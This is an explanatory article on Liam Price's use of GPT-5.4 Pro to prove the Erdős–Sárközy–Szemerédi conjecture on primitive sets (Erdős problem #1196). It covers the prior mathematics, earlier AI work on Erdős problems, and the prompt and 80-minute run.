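# How Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve Erdős problem #1196

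## The problem and what was proved about it before 2026

Erdős problem #1196 is a number theory question about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The question is how large a certain sum over such a set can be when every member is large. Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed it in the 1960s. On 13 April 2026 Liam Price gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model that OpenAI offers to paying subscribers, and after about 80 minutes the model returned a proof. Price was 23 and, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, had no advanced training in mathematics.

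How much GPT-5.4 Pro added depends on what people had already proved. The mathematics requires little beyond prime numbers and logarithms, and most of the earlier work builds on a three-page note that Erdős published in 1935.

### Primitive sets and the Erdős sum

A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is primitive if no member divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {3, 5, 12} is not, because 3 divides 12. The primes form a primitive set, since a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself. The whole numbers above x and up to 2x also form one for any x, because the next multiple of any number a in that range is 2a, which is greater than 2x. The most important examples for this problem are the sets of numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats. For k = 2, the set begins 4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15. Multiplying a member by any whole number greater than 1 adds at least one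 prime factor, so no member can divide another.

The study of primitive sets grew out of work on abundant numbers (numbers smaller than the sum of their proper divisors), as Jared Duker Lichtman recounts in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture* (2022). People then began to study primitive sets for their own sake and asked how large one can be. Size is usually measured by density, the share of the whole numbers up to N that belong to the set as N grows. Erdős (1935), in *Note on sequences of integers no one of which is divisible by any other*, records that he, Chowla and Davenport had asked whether the density is always zero, and that Besicovitch had proved it is not. A primitive set can contain nearly half of the numbers up to N for some arbitrarily large values of N. It cannot contain more than half of the numbers up to 2n. Each of these numbers is a power of 2 times one of only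 n odd numbers, so any n + 1 of them include two with the same odd part, and the smaller of those two divides the larger.

Density is an awkward measure here because it can swing between nearly a half and nearly zero as N changes. Erdős instead used what is now called the Erdős sum. For a set A, it is written f(A) and is the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a of A. Here log a is the natural logarithm of a, the power to which e = 2.718… must be raised to give a. It grows very slowly, from about 2.3 when a is 10 to about 13.8 when a is a million and 27.6 when a is a million million. For the set {4, 6, 9}, the three terms are 0.180, 0.093 and 0.051, so the Erdős sum is 0.324.

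The sum of 1/(a log a) over all whole numbers a from 2 to N grows without limit, though only about as fast as log log N. Erdős proved in 1935 that no primitive set's sum exceeds a single constant. The review of his note in Zentralblatt MATH's *Publications of (and about) Paul Erdös* states that, as a consequence, a primitive set's share of the whole numbers up to N must approach zero along some increasing sequence of values of N. If the set always contained at least a fixed positive share of those numbers, its sum would grow at least about as fast as that share of log log N.

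For the primes the sum is 1.6366…. For the numbers above x and up to 2x it is roughly log 2/log x, which is about 0.05 when x is a million and tends to 0. The numbers with exactly k prime factors behave more strangely. Lichtman (2019), in *Almost primes and the Banks-Martin conjecture*, computed their sums to twenty digits:

| k | Erdős sum of the numbers with exactly k prime factors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63662 |
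| 2 | 1.14482 |
| 3 | 1.03084 |
| 4 | 0.99734 |
| 5 | 0.98888 |
| 6 | 0.98875 |
| 7 | 0.99102 |
| 8 | 0.99354 |
| 9 | 0.99562 |
| 10 | 0.99715 |

These sums decrease until k = 6 and then increase, contrary to a 2013 conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin that they always decrease. Lichtman proved that the sums tend to 1.

Nobody could have found this by adding up terms, because the sum converges too slowly. For k = 4, the numbers up to 10^12 contribute less than half of the total. The terms that matter come from numbers around e^(e^k), which has 24 digits for k = 4 and more than nine thousand for k = 10. Lichtman's computation instead uses the fact that 1/(a log a) equals the integral of a^(−s) over all s from 1 upwards. This turns the whole sum into an integral of functions built from the Riemann zeta function, which computers can evaluate quickly. The slow convergence also rules out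 a numerical approach to the conjecture itself, which concerns very large numbers.

### The conjecture

From here on, o(1) stands for an error that shrinks to zero as x grows, at an unspecified rate. O(1/log x) is more specific and stands for an error of at most some constant times 1/log x.

Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if A is a primitive set and every member of A is at least x, then

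f(A) ≤ 1 + o(1).

The same error bound must hold for all such sets. For any margin, say 0.001, there should be a threshold such that every primitive set of integers above it has a sum of at most 1.001. Terence Tao, the UCLA mathematician who later helped to rework the model's proof, wrote on his blog that this was among the best-known open problems about primitive sets (What's new, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026)).

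Sources differ slightly on the conjecture's date. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), the paper in which Price, Lichtman, Tao and five others wrote up the solution, dates it to 1966, and most accounts follow. The survey it cites for the conjecture, however, belongs to a colloquium held in Debrecen in 1968 and was published in 1970, according to Zentralblatt MATH. Lichtman's 2022 paper accordingly gives the date as 1968. The earlier date may have persisted because the survey has the same title as a 1966 paper by Erdős, Sárközi and Szemerédi, *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers*. That paper studied infinite sequences in which each number divides the next, which is the subject of a companion problem, #1217.

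Nothing smaller than 1 would do on the right-hand side, and the table above already contains the reason. The smallest number with exactly k prime factors is 2^k. So for any x, however large, one can choose k with 2^k at least x, and the numbers with exactly k prime factors then form a primitive set lying entirely above x. Their sum is close to 1. Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong (2023), in *On Erdős sums of almost primes*, determined how close: the sum is

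1 − (0.0656… + o(1)) k²/2^k.

At k = 20, where every member of the set exceeds a million, the shortfall from 1 is about 0.0000145.

The primes have a much larger sum overall, but nearly all of it comes from the smallest ones. The prime 2 contributes 0.72 and 3 another 0.30, while all the primes above a million contribute only about 0.07. So when only large numbers were allowed, the largest known sums came from sets of numbers with many prime factors. The conjecture is, in effect, that any advantage another set has over these shrinks to zero as x grows.

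### Erdős's argument of 1935

Erdős's proof gives a bound of the right form, but with the constant 1.781 instead of 1. Lichtman and Pomerance's *The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets* (2018) has the version of the proof that is easiest to follow.

It needs one fact about primes. Take the whole numbers and strike out the multiples of 2, then the multiples of 3, then those of 5, and so on through all the primes below x. Striking out multiples of p leaves a share 1 − 1/p of what was there, so the share that survives everything is the product of the factors 1 − 1/p over all primes p below x. For x = 10 it is 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7, or about 0.229. Franz Mertens proved in the nineteenth century that for large x this product is very nearly

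1/(e^γ log x).

Here γ = 0.5772… is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, the amount by which 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n exceeds log n in the limit, and e^γ is about 1.781. At x = 100 the product is 0.1203 and the formula gives 0.1219. (By a companion theorem, also due to Mertens, the sum of (log p)/p over the primes up to x is log x plus an error that stays bounded. No γ appears in the main term there, and it is this version that the 2026 proof relies on.)

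Now let A be a primitive set, and write P(a) for the largest prime factor of a. Each a in A has a family of multiples, consisting of a itself and every number am in which all prime factors of m are at least P(a). For example, the largest prime factor of 10 is 5, so m cannot be divisible by 2 or 3, and the family is 10, 50, 70, 110, 130 and so on.

These families do not overlap. For example, the prime factors of 60 in increasing order are 2, 2, 3 and 5. If 60 belongs to the family of a, then the primes of a are the small ones and the primes of m are the large ones, so a must be the product of the first one, two, three or four primes in the list, which is 2, 4, 12 or 60. Each of these divides the next, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them, and 60 lies in at most one family. The same argument works for any number.

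Since the families are disjoint sets of whole numbers, their densities add up to at most 1. And the density of each is easy to write down. One number in a is a multiple of a, and among the multipliers m the share with no prime factor below P(a) is the product that Mertens estimated. For a = 10 this gives 1/10 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/30. In general the density is about

1/(e^γ a log P(a)).

Each term of the Erdős sum is 1/(a log a). Since P(a) is never larger than a, it is at most e^γ times the density of the family. Summing over all members of A gives f(A) ≤ e^γ + o(1), where e^γ is about 1.781.

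The approximation in Mertens' theorem requires an o(1) term only for the primes in A, and primes above x contribute very little. For every composite a, the inequality holds with no error term, because a composite number is at least twice its largest prime factor, and this factor of two is enough when combined with an explicit form of the theorem.

Erdős claimed only that some absolute constant exists, but Alexeev and colleagues describe the bound e^γ + o(1) as implicit in his paper. Proving a bound of e^γ for all primitive sets, including those with small numbers, took longer. Erdős and Zhenxiang Zhang got a bound of 2.886 from the original argument, Robin improved it to 2.77, and Erdős and Zhang then reached 1.84 by another method. Lichtman and Pomerance later proved that f(A) is below e^γ for every primitive set. An earlier paper by Clark had claimed nearly the same result, but Lichtman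 and Pomerance considered its argument incomplete.

The factor of 1.781, which is e^γ, comes from the one wasteful step in Erdős's argument, replacing log a by log P(a). This loses nothing when a is prime and a lot when a is a product of many primes of moderate size. Take the numbers with exactly k prime factors. Every number with at least k prime factors lies in the family of the product of its k smallest primes, and the numbers with fewer have density zero, so the families together have density 1. The Erdős sum over the numbers with exactly k prime factors is therefore close to e^γ times an average of log P(a)/log a. Gorodetsky and colleagues showed that this average tends to e^(−γ), about 0.56, as k grows, so the two factors cancel and the sum tends to 1. Erdős's argument thus overestimates the sum by the full factor of e^γ for the sets that ought to be the worst case.

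Lichtman proved in 2022 that more careful estimates within the same scheme cannot lower the bound e^γ ≈ 1.781. Erdős's argument doesn't need the full assumption that no member of A divides another. It uses only the weaker condition that no member is the product of the first few primes in another member's list. The set {3, 6} satisfies this condition even though 3 divides 6, because the list for 6 starts with 2. Some sets that satisfy the weaker condition have sums as close to e^γ as one likes, even when all their members are required to be arbitrarily large. Any proof of a better constant therefore has to use divisibility relations that Erdős's argument does not use.

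Alexeev and colleagues also describe this argument using a process they call the Mertens chain, which starts from a number and keeps dividing by the largest prime factor, as in 60, 12, 4, 2, 1. Each number in the chain divides the one before it, so a primitive set contains at most one of them. The rest of the argument calculates how often the chain visits each number. The proof that GPT-5.4 Pro found can be read as replacing this deterministic process with a random one, the von Mangoldt chain, which may also divide by other factors.

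### From 1.781 to 1.399

Lichtman made the first improvement to the constant for large numbers in his 2022 paper by looking at the second-largest prime factor as well as the largest.

Each member a of A can be written as a = P(a)^(1+v), where v measures how far a is from being prime: v is 0 for a prime and about 0.16 for 3027 = 3 × 1009. Erdős's wasteful step overstates the term for a by a factor of 1 + v. If every member of A had v at least 1, one could halve the bound and bring it below 1. The difficulty comes from members with small v, each a very large prime times something small, because the step overstates their terms only slightly.

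Lichtman showed that a primitive set cannot have many of these. If, for some v between 0 and 1, every member a is composite and less than P(a)^(1+v), then the densities of the members' families add up to at most about √v, whereas Erdős's argument gives a bound of 1.

The idea is to give each troublesome member several families instead of one. For 3027, with v = 0.16, the second-largest prime factor is 3. The permitted multipliers c are the numbers whose prime factors all lie between 3 and 3^(1/√v), which here is 3^2.5, or about 15.6, so those primes are 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Each c gives a family, that of 3027c, formed as before. Lichtman proved that these families are still disjoint across all members of A and all their permitted multipliers. If two of them overlapped, either one member of A would divide another, which is forbidden, or the largest prime of one member would be among the primes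 allowed in c, which is impossible because the assumption on v makes that prime too large. This is where the proof uses primitivity itself rather than the weaker condition.

The family of 3027c has 1/c times the density of the family of 3027. The sum of 1/c over all the permitted c, including c = 1, is 3/2 × 5/4 × 7/6 × 11/10 × 13/12, or about 2.6. In general, again by Mertens' theorem, the sum is about 1/√v, which is 2.5 in this case. The families for each troublesome member therefore have a combined density about 1/√v times what Erdős counted for that member. The total density is still at most 1, so the original families have a total density of at most about √v.

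The last step is to find the worst mixture of members. A set that wants a large sum will use as many members with small v as the limit permits, then as many with slightly larger v, and so on until the allowance √v reaches 1 at v = 1. Members at level v carry the discount 1/(1 + v), and the allowance grows at the rate 1/(2√v). The total is the integral of 1/(2√v (1 + v)) from 0 to 1, which is π/4. Hence

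f(A) ≤ e^γ π/4 + o(1),

about 1.399. That was still the best bound when Price opened ChatGPT in April 2026.

The same estimates settled a separate and more famous question. Erdős had asked, in 1986 by Lichtman's dating, whether the primes have the largest Erdős sum of all primitive sets, small numbers allowed. Since 1.399 is less than 1.6366, composite numbers look too weak to compete, and Lichtman turned this into a proof. He sorted the members of A by their smallest prime factor. If p is an odd prime that is not in A, then all the members with smallest prime factor p together contribute less than 0.901 times what p alone would contribute, so throwing them out and putting in p raises the sum. The prime 2 resists this treatment. When 2 is missing, the method bounds the even members by 0.80, and 2 contributes only 0.72. Lichtman got round the difficulty by bounding the entire sum of any primitive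 set without 2, which comes out below 1.60. Whether the even members can ever beat 2 on their own remained open. (The paper of 2026 answers that and also contains a shorter proof of the theorem.)

Scientific American reports that the theorem was part of Lichtman's doctoral thesis. The theorem holds more narrowly than one might expect from the numbers 1.399 and 1.6366. If one changes the weight from 1/(a log a) to 1/(a(log a + h)), the primes no longer give the largest sum once h passes about 1.04.

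### The attempt to use more primes

Lichtman also tried to prove the conjecture about large numbers but did not succeed. The limit 3^(1/√v) in the example above is the highest his proof of disjointness allows. He noted in the 2022 paper that a higher limit would immediately improve the factor π/4, but he did not have one.

Lichtman described his further plan after the fact, in the discussion under *Erdős Problem #1196*, the problem's page in Thomas Bloom's online catalogue. Erdős's argument tracks the largest prime factor of each number, and Lichtman's tracks the largest two. The natural extension was to repeat the step k times, building a nested series of sets that capture the k largest prime factors, and then to let k grow. In the limit, the argument would use the full factorisation of each number, and the constant might come down to 1.

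The last step, finding the worst mixture, was the difficult one. The 2022 proof has one variable, v, and the worst case is immediately clear. With more primes, the same translation leads to an optimisation problem over k-dimensional integrals, which Lichtman called "quite complicated" and had not been able to solve in general.

In the same discussion, Tao thought in retrospect that the older approaches had relied on too little information, because they used only a number's size and its largest prime factor, while a successful proof has to keep track of all the primes. He had first contrasted continuous and discrete methods, but another contributor objected that Erdős's and Lichtman's arguments are both thoroughly discrete, and if anything too discrete, because they sort whole numbers into separate families instead of spreading weight over them. Tao then restated his view in terms of size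 and factorisation. The two diagnoses seem compatible, because Erdős's scheme assigns a number to a family according to a fixed order of its primes, and that order gives the largest prime its special role.

Lichtman wrote in Bloom's discussion thread that he had occasionally asked Noam Brown of OpenAI about the optimisation problem, and more recently Freddie Manners at Google DeepMind, with mixed results for small values of k.

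## How Price and Barreto worked on Erdős problems before April 2026

Price had none of Lichtman's preparation for #1196. He and his friend Kevin Barreto had been giving ChatGPT problems from Bloom's catalogue since late 2025, and #1196 was one of many.

### Who they are

Price and Barreto are both in their early twenties. They became friends in the summer of 2025 in an online Discord community about AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In April 2026, Barreto was a second-year mathematics student at the University of Cambridge. He said that month that he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. He therefore had a personal connection to the company when he commented on its model's proof.

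Accounts differ on where Price is from and whether he went to college. Castelvecchi's Nature feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) says he lives in southwest England and has not yet attended university. Quanta Magazine reports that he studied some mathematics in college and left before finishing. Both may be right, since "college" in Britain often means a school for 16- to 18-year-olds. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) calls him an amateur mathematician from the US but gives no further detail, so England is better supported.

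### Lost solutions

A problem that Bloom's site lists as open may have had a published solution for decades. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rule of thumb that "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one.

Language models turned out to be good at finding solutions in the literature. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem #339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution, according to Howlett's *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (2026). Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to track down solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.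 OpenAI researchers said publicly that the model had "found" solutions to Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* calls this technically true, but the model had found them in the literature. Bloom called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation, because "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper solving the problem.

Sawhney also used GPT-5 Pro on a problem that was still open. Problem #848 asks for the largest set of numbers up to N such that, for any members a and b, the square of some prime divides ab + 1. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 (7, 32, 57 and so on) have this property, because 25 always divides ab + 1. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies led by OpenAI, describes the solution as joint work by Sawhney and the model, building on comments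 that three other people had posted online. An expert chose the problem and steered the conversation, which was very different from what Price and Barreto were about to try.

### From a free account to problem #728

Scientific American credits Price and Barreto with starting the craze for using AI on Erdős problems, though Sawhney's searches came first. The pair began in late 2025 by giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from Bloom's site. By December they were giving the models whole batches of problems. An AI researcher then gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription to encourage their "vibe mathing". The phrase echoes "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software and judging it by whether it seems to work, without studying the code. The subscriptions probably arrived before Christmas, since Feng and colleagues attribute the pair's next result to GPT-5.2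 Pro, the model for paying users.

Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem #333, about sums of sets of integers. He wrote that he and Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously and that no human had solved before. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked the site's members to search the literature more thoroughly.

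They were more successful on 4 January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem #728. The problem concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a + b is no larger than n, then a! × b! always divides n!. If a + b exceeds n by k, a! × b! may not divide n!, but it may still divide n! × k!. For example, if n = 6, a = 5 and b = 3, the excess k is 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1440. The problem asks how large the excess can be when this division works. Taken literally, it is too easy, because very large a and b give an enormous excess, so contributors to Bloom's site had to work out which restrictions Erdős and his co-authors probably intended. The model proved that even if a and b must both stay well below n, the excess can be close to any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n.

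Sothanaphan (2026) explains the argument in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. With n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, the question becomes whether the number of ways to choose k objects from m + k divides the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. By a theorem of Kummer, the number of times a prime p divides the second number equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For m = 3, the binary sum is 11 + 11 = 110, which takes two carries, and the number of ways to choose 3 objects from 6 is 20, which is divisible by 2² but not by 2³. Each base-p digit of m that is at least p/2 forces a carry, and a typical m has many such digits, so small primes usually divide the second number many times. When they do, a small prime p can divide the first number more times than the second only if a high power of p divides one of m + 1, …, m + k, which is rare. Counting the exceptions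 for every prime up to 2k shows that they cannot cover every m between M and 2M once M is large, so at least one m works for all these primes at once. Primes above 2k cause no difficulty.

Barreto passed the proof to Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, which translated it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and frequent contributor to the site, had ChatGPT turn the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics. In his write-up, Sothanaphan names only Barreto as the operator of the two AI systems and thanks a user called Leeham, apparently Price, for taking part in the discussion. Quanta Magazine credits both Barreto and Price with the solution.

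This time nobody found an earlier solution. Sothanaphan describes #728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system acting autonomously. Tao wrote that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. The method was much less new than the result, since Carl Pomerance had already used the random-looking behaviour of digits to prove that, for any fixed k and almost every m, m + k divides the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. The new proof lets k grow with m and handles a more complicated divisor. After Sothanaphan circulated a first version of his write-up, Pomerance extended his own work and reached similar results.

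Modified versions of the argument soon solved problems #729 and #401. GPT-5.2 Pro also settled #205 by showing that not every large number is a power of two plus a number with few prime factors. Barreto was partly responsible for all three solutions, and in a paper with Feng and others he stressed how closely the proofs follow earlier human ones. The solution to #205, for instance, resembles a rough argument that Wouter van Doorn, an amateur with most of a master's degree in mathematics, had posted in the problem's discussion thread.

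### The routine

Price and Barreto noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they therefore learned to word their prompts differently, "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is".

Price pasted each proposed solution into a fresh conversation and asked the model to check it. If the model found errors, he had it try again, and he repeated this until he had a solution that looked workable. He did this by hand, though AI companies automate the same kind of loop in software.

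The loop improves a proof but cannot establish that it is correct. Castelvecchi notes that language models miss many errors and report some that don't exist. The loop stops when the model finds no more errors, so any error it cannot detect remains in the proof. Price says he does not understand enough mathematics to catch such errors. He relied on Barreto, who could read the output and find mathematicians willing to check it, and in some cases on a formal proof in Lean. Specialists were easy to reach through the site because Bloom had added a comment section in August 2025, where anyone could post a proof under the relevant problem.

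Bloom has since complained about people who skip the human part of this process. He described papers of 100 to 200 pages for which an AI wrote the proof, checked it and drafted the text. No human has read these papers, he said, or will ever read them.

Some problems took many requests. Price later wrote in the discussion thread for #1196 that #851 had taken more than 20 continuations (further messages asking the model to carry on from where it stopped) and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning. He said the model had solved #1196 in one attempt of about 80 minutes.

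Problem #851 is related to #205. In the 1930s Romanoff proved that numbers of the form 2^k + p, where p is a prime, make up at least a fixed positive share of all whole numbers. For example, 127 is not a power of two plus a prime, but it equals 4 + 123, and 123 = 3 × 41 has only two prime divisors. As stated in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 851*, the problem is whether one can bring the share as close to 100 per cent as one likes by replacing the prime with a number that has at most r prime divisors and making r large enough. A copy of the site's entry from 19 January 2026, *Problem #851*, lists no progress beyond Romanoff's theorem, so the long session that Price described probably took place between then and April.

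### How much the earlier results were worth

The mistake over #333 was typical of the period. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. An automatic check discarded most of the output and left 212 responses that might be correct. Feng and colleagues report how mathematicians judged the 200 of these that they could clearly mark right or wrong:

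| Judgement | Responses |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, with a solution already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

Three of the five new solutions answered only one part of a multi-part problem, and the team thought none of the five would make a research paper. The number was once as high as nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts found that some problems had already been solved and others had been misread. It may have fallen further, since later accounts, including *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), put it at four.

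Searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant took the team longer than checking the proofs. A formal proof in Lean doesn't help with either task. It is also hard to tell whether a model rediscovered a proof or absorbed it in training. For three of the eight known solutions, the logs of Aletheia's reasoning showed no sign that it had copied the published argument, but the idea could still have come from its training data. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". For example, Aletheia solved problem #397, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same simple counterexample. Someone then noticed that the problem was nearly identical to a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

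Human mathematicians rarely publish a result that turns out to be decades old. Feng and colleagues think this happened so often here because the solutions were too simple to have drawn much attention. For example, the answer to #1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't know they were solving an Erdős problem. That explanation is unlikely to apply to #1196, on which Lichtman had published partial progress and then got stuck.

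Credit for a solution could also change later. In January 2026 Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #281, and Tao called this perhaps the clearest case yet of an AI solving an open problem. An earlier solution was then found, though Tao said the model's proof was "rather different", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

Between October and mid-February, AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature. Howlett counted at least two cases in which a model had produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told him that most Erdős problems are isolated questions whose solutions need not have wider implications. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that parts of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual result.

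Success was also rare, which was easy to miss because people seldom announce their failures. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up a database in January to record AI attempts on Erdős problems, and it showed a success rate of one to two per cent, mostly on the easier problems. That rate was not necessarily discouraging for Price and Barreto, because someone with a subscription and a list of more than 600 open problems could still solve a few, provided he could tell which attempts had succeeded.

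## The session of 13 April 2026: the prompt, the run and the first check

Price gave #1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro on what Scientific American describes as an idle Monday afternoon. "I was just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes," he told the magazine. He didn't know what the problem was about or that Lichtman had spent years on it. He recalled in *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026), an episode of the BBC radio programme More or Less, that he was sitting at his computer trying problems, "not really expecting anything to come of it".

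The ChatGPT conversation is public and contains the prompt, the time the model took, a summary of its reasoning and its answer. A contributor to the thread on Bloom's site posted the link, and Alexeev and colleagues also include it in their paper. The events before and after the conversation are less certain, because the evidence for them is what Price, Lichtman and others later told reporters or wrote online.

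### The prompt

The prompt is easiest to read on the forum Hacker News, in pr337h4m's thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, which discusses the Scientific American article. A reader called adamgordonbell copied the prompt there from the published conversation. It is 50 words long, excluding the problem itself.

Price began his prompt with "don't search the internet". ChatGPT can search the web while it works on an answer. A search might have turned up a forgotten solution, as one had for Sawhney in October 2025, but it would also have led to Bloom's page, which listed #1196 as open. Price and Barreto had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress once told that nobody knew the answer. One commenter in pr337h4m's discussion thought this instruction was the key to the result, because otherwise the model might have concluded that the problem was impossible. Another replied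 that OpenAI had trained the model on the internet anyway.

The reply is fair, because the ban applies only to searches during the run. The model's training data could easily have included Lichtman's papers and the fact that the conjecture was open. But the ban does make it less likely that the model looked up a published proof.

Price then told the model that this was a test of how well it could "craft non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". People who set tests usually know the answers, so the wording suggests that a solution exists. Barreto had described the pair's earlier prompts as "gaslighting" the model about how easy a problem was. This prompt is milder. Price didn't mention that the problem was open, but he also didn't call it easy or claim that anyone had solved it, and by asking for something novel he hinted that a textbook argument might not be enough.

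The same sentence describes the task as a "number theory and primitive sets" problem, and the inner quotation marks are Price's own. He probably copied the subject labels from Bloom's site. Nothing else in the 50 words is specific to #1196, so he could have reused the prompt for any other problem by changing the label and the question. Price told *More or Less* that he had come up with a clever prompt, but any cleverness in it was general, because he did not know enough about this problem to tailor the wording to it.

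The request came next: "Provide a full unconditional proof or disproof of the problem." The word "full" excludes partial progress. Lowering Lichtman's bound from 1.399 to 1.2, for example, would have interested specialists but would not have answered the question. "Unconditional" excludes proofs that assume an unproved conjecture about the primes, which are common in number theory. Without that word, a model could assume whatever it needed and still present the result as a theorem.

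The word "disproof" leaves open whether the conjecture is true. In April 2026 nobody could rule out a disproof, because the best proven bound was still well above 1, and some plausible conjectures about these sums, such as Banks and Martin's, had failed. The model considered both possibilities. Tao noticed in the summary of its reasoning that it started to search for counterexamples at one point.

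After the problem, Price added a reminder that the argument "may require non-trivial, creative and novel elements". This repeats the three adjectives from the start of the prompt and adds no information about the problem. He probably meant it to discourage the model from stopping when the first standard method fails.

Price didn't suggest a method, mention Erdős, Lichtman or any earlier result, or indicate whether the conjecture was true. He also didn't ask the model to say so if it found neither a proof nor a disproof. A model that has to produce one or the other may produce something that only looks like a proof. Repeat runs are better evidence than the prompt itself of whether the wording helped.

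### What Price pasted in

adamgordonbell's copy has a placeholder where Price pasted the problem. On Bloom's site, the problem is a single question containing one formula and a bracketed explanation of "primitive".

Below the question, the page also has remarks that attribute the conjecture to Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi, give Lichtman's bound, and describe what he and others proved about numbers with exactly k prime factors. If Price had pasted these too, he would have told the model that the problem was a published conjecture, how far people had got, and which sets come closest to the limit. Physics World reports that he entered the problem statement "without other information". This overlooks the 50 words around the problem, but it suggests that he pasted only the question. The placeholder is also consistent with this, as is the lack of any mention of the problem's status in the rest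 of the prompt.

The question in #1196 was unusually suitable for pasting into GPT-5.4 Pro because it defines its one technical term and specifies what happens to the error. A correct proof of the literal statement therefore also proves the conjecture, so Price did not need to understand the problem to pose it properly. With #728, by contrast, contributors first had to work out what Erdős meant.

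### GPT-5.4 Pro and what it cost

GPT-5.4 Pro is a reasoning model. It writes a long working text before it answers, in which it can test approaches and abandon those that fail, whereas an ordinary language model starts its answer straight away. The Pro version uses more computing power on this stage than the standard one, and a reply can take an hour or more. ChatGPT shows users only a condensed version of the working text, called the reasoning summary.

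"Extended reasoning" means a longer working stage. ChatGPT's setting for this is called Extended Thinking. Some readers in pr337h4m's discussion selected it when they tried the problem on the next version, GPT-5.5 Pro. A longer working stage helps with a problem like #1196 because most approaches to it fail, and a model that has to answer quickly can try only a few. It doesn't guarantee a solution, because a model can spend an hour on a bad idea.

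Price used GPT-5.4 Pro, a general-purpose language model, through the ordinary ChatGPT website. He had no proof-checking software and no team of cooperating AI agents. Castelvecchi points out that many recent advances have come from general-purpose models without special mathematical training, rather than from systems like Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes its proofs directly in a formal language such as Lean.

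The main obstacle to doing what Price did was the subscription. intercst, in *Amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem that stumped experts*, gives its price as $200 a month. Commenters in pr337h4m's discussion mention two Pro subscriptions, at $100 and $200, though they were talking about GPT-5.5 Pro. Price paid nothing, because an AI researcher had given him his subscription. The fee is the same however many problems a subscriber tries, within any limits OpenAI sets, which suits someone who works through a list and expects most attempts to fail. The free plan offered a much smaller model, and a reader who tried Price's prompt on it reported coming nowhere close to a solution.

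### The run

The published conversation shows the line "Thought for 80m 17s" above the answer. This is the best evidence for the 80 or so minutes that Price and most news reports give. It measures elapsed time, so it depends on the speed of OpenAI's computers as well as on how much the model wrote. The research consultancy Arb Research later ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the same problem ten times, and every run finished sooner, nine of them in 37 to 68 minutes.

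One contributor to Bloom's thread said the published reasoning was 55 pages long. A reader on Hacker News enjoyed seeing the model write "Interesting!" along the way and compared the text to a mathematician's notepad. The comparison is not quite accurate, because the text is ChatGPT's summary of its notes. Tao could not tell from the summary where the proof's main idea had come from.

Price did not intervene during those 80 minutes, and Alexeev and colleagues call this an "autonomous run". By comparison, Sawhney had steered GPT-5 Pro through problem #848, and Price had needed more than 20 follow-up messages for #851. The term is accurate for the time between the prompt and the answer, but Price chose the problem and the model and then decided what to do with the answer.

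GPT-5.4 Pro answered that the conjecture is true and proved slightly more than Price had asked for. According to Alexeev and colleagues, the run produced the initial proof of their first theorem, which has the error O(1/log x) instead of the conjecture's o(1). The theorem therefore gives a definite rate, which the conjecture did not require. The rate is slow. Squaring x doubles its logarithm, so the bound on the excess over 1 only halves when x goes from a million to a million million.

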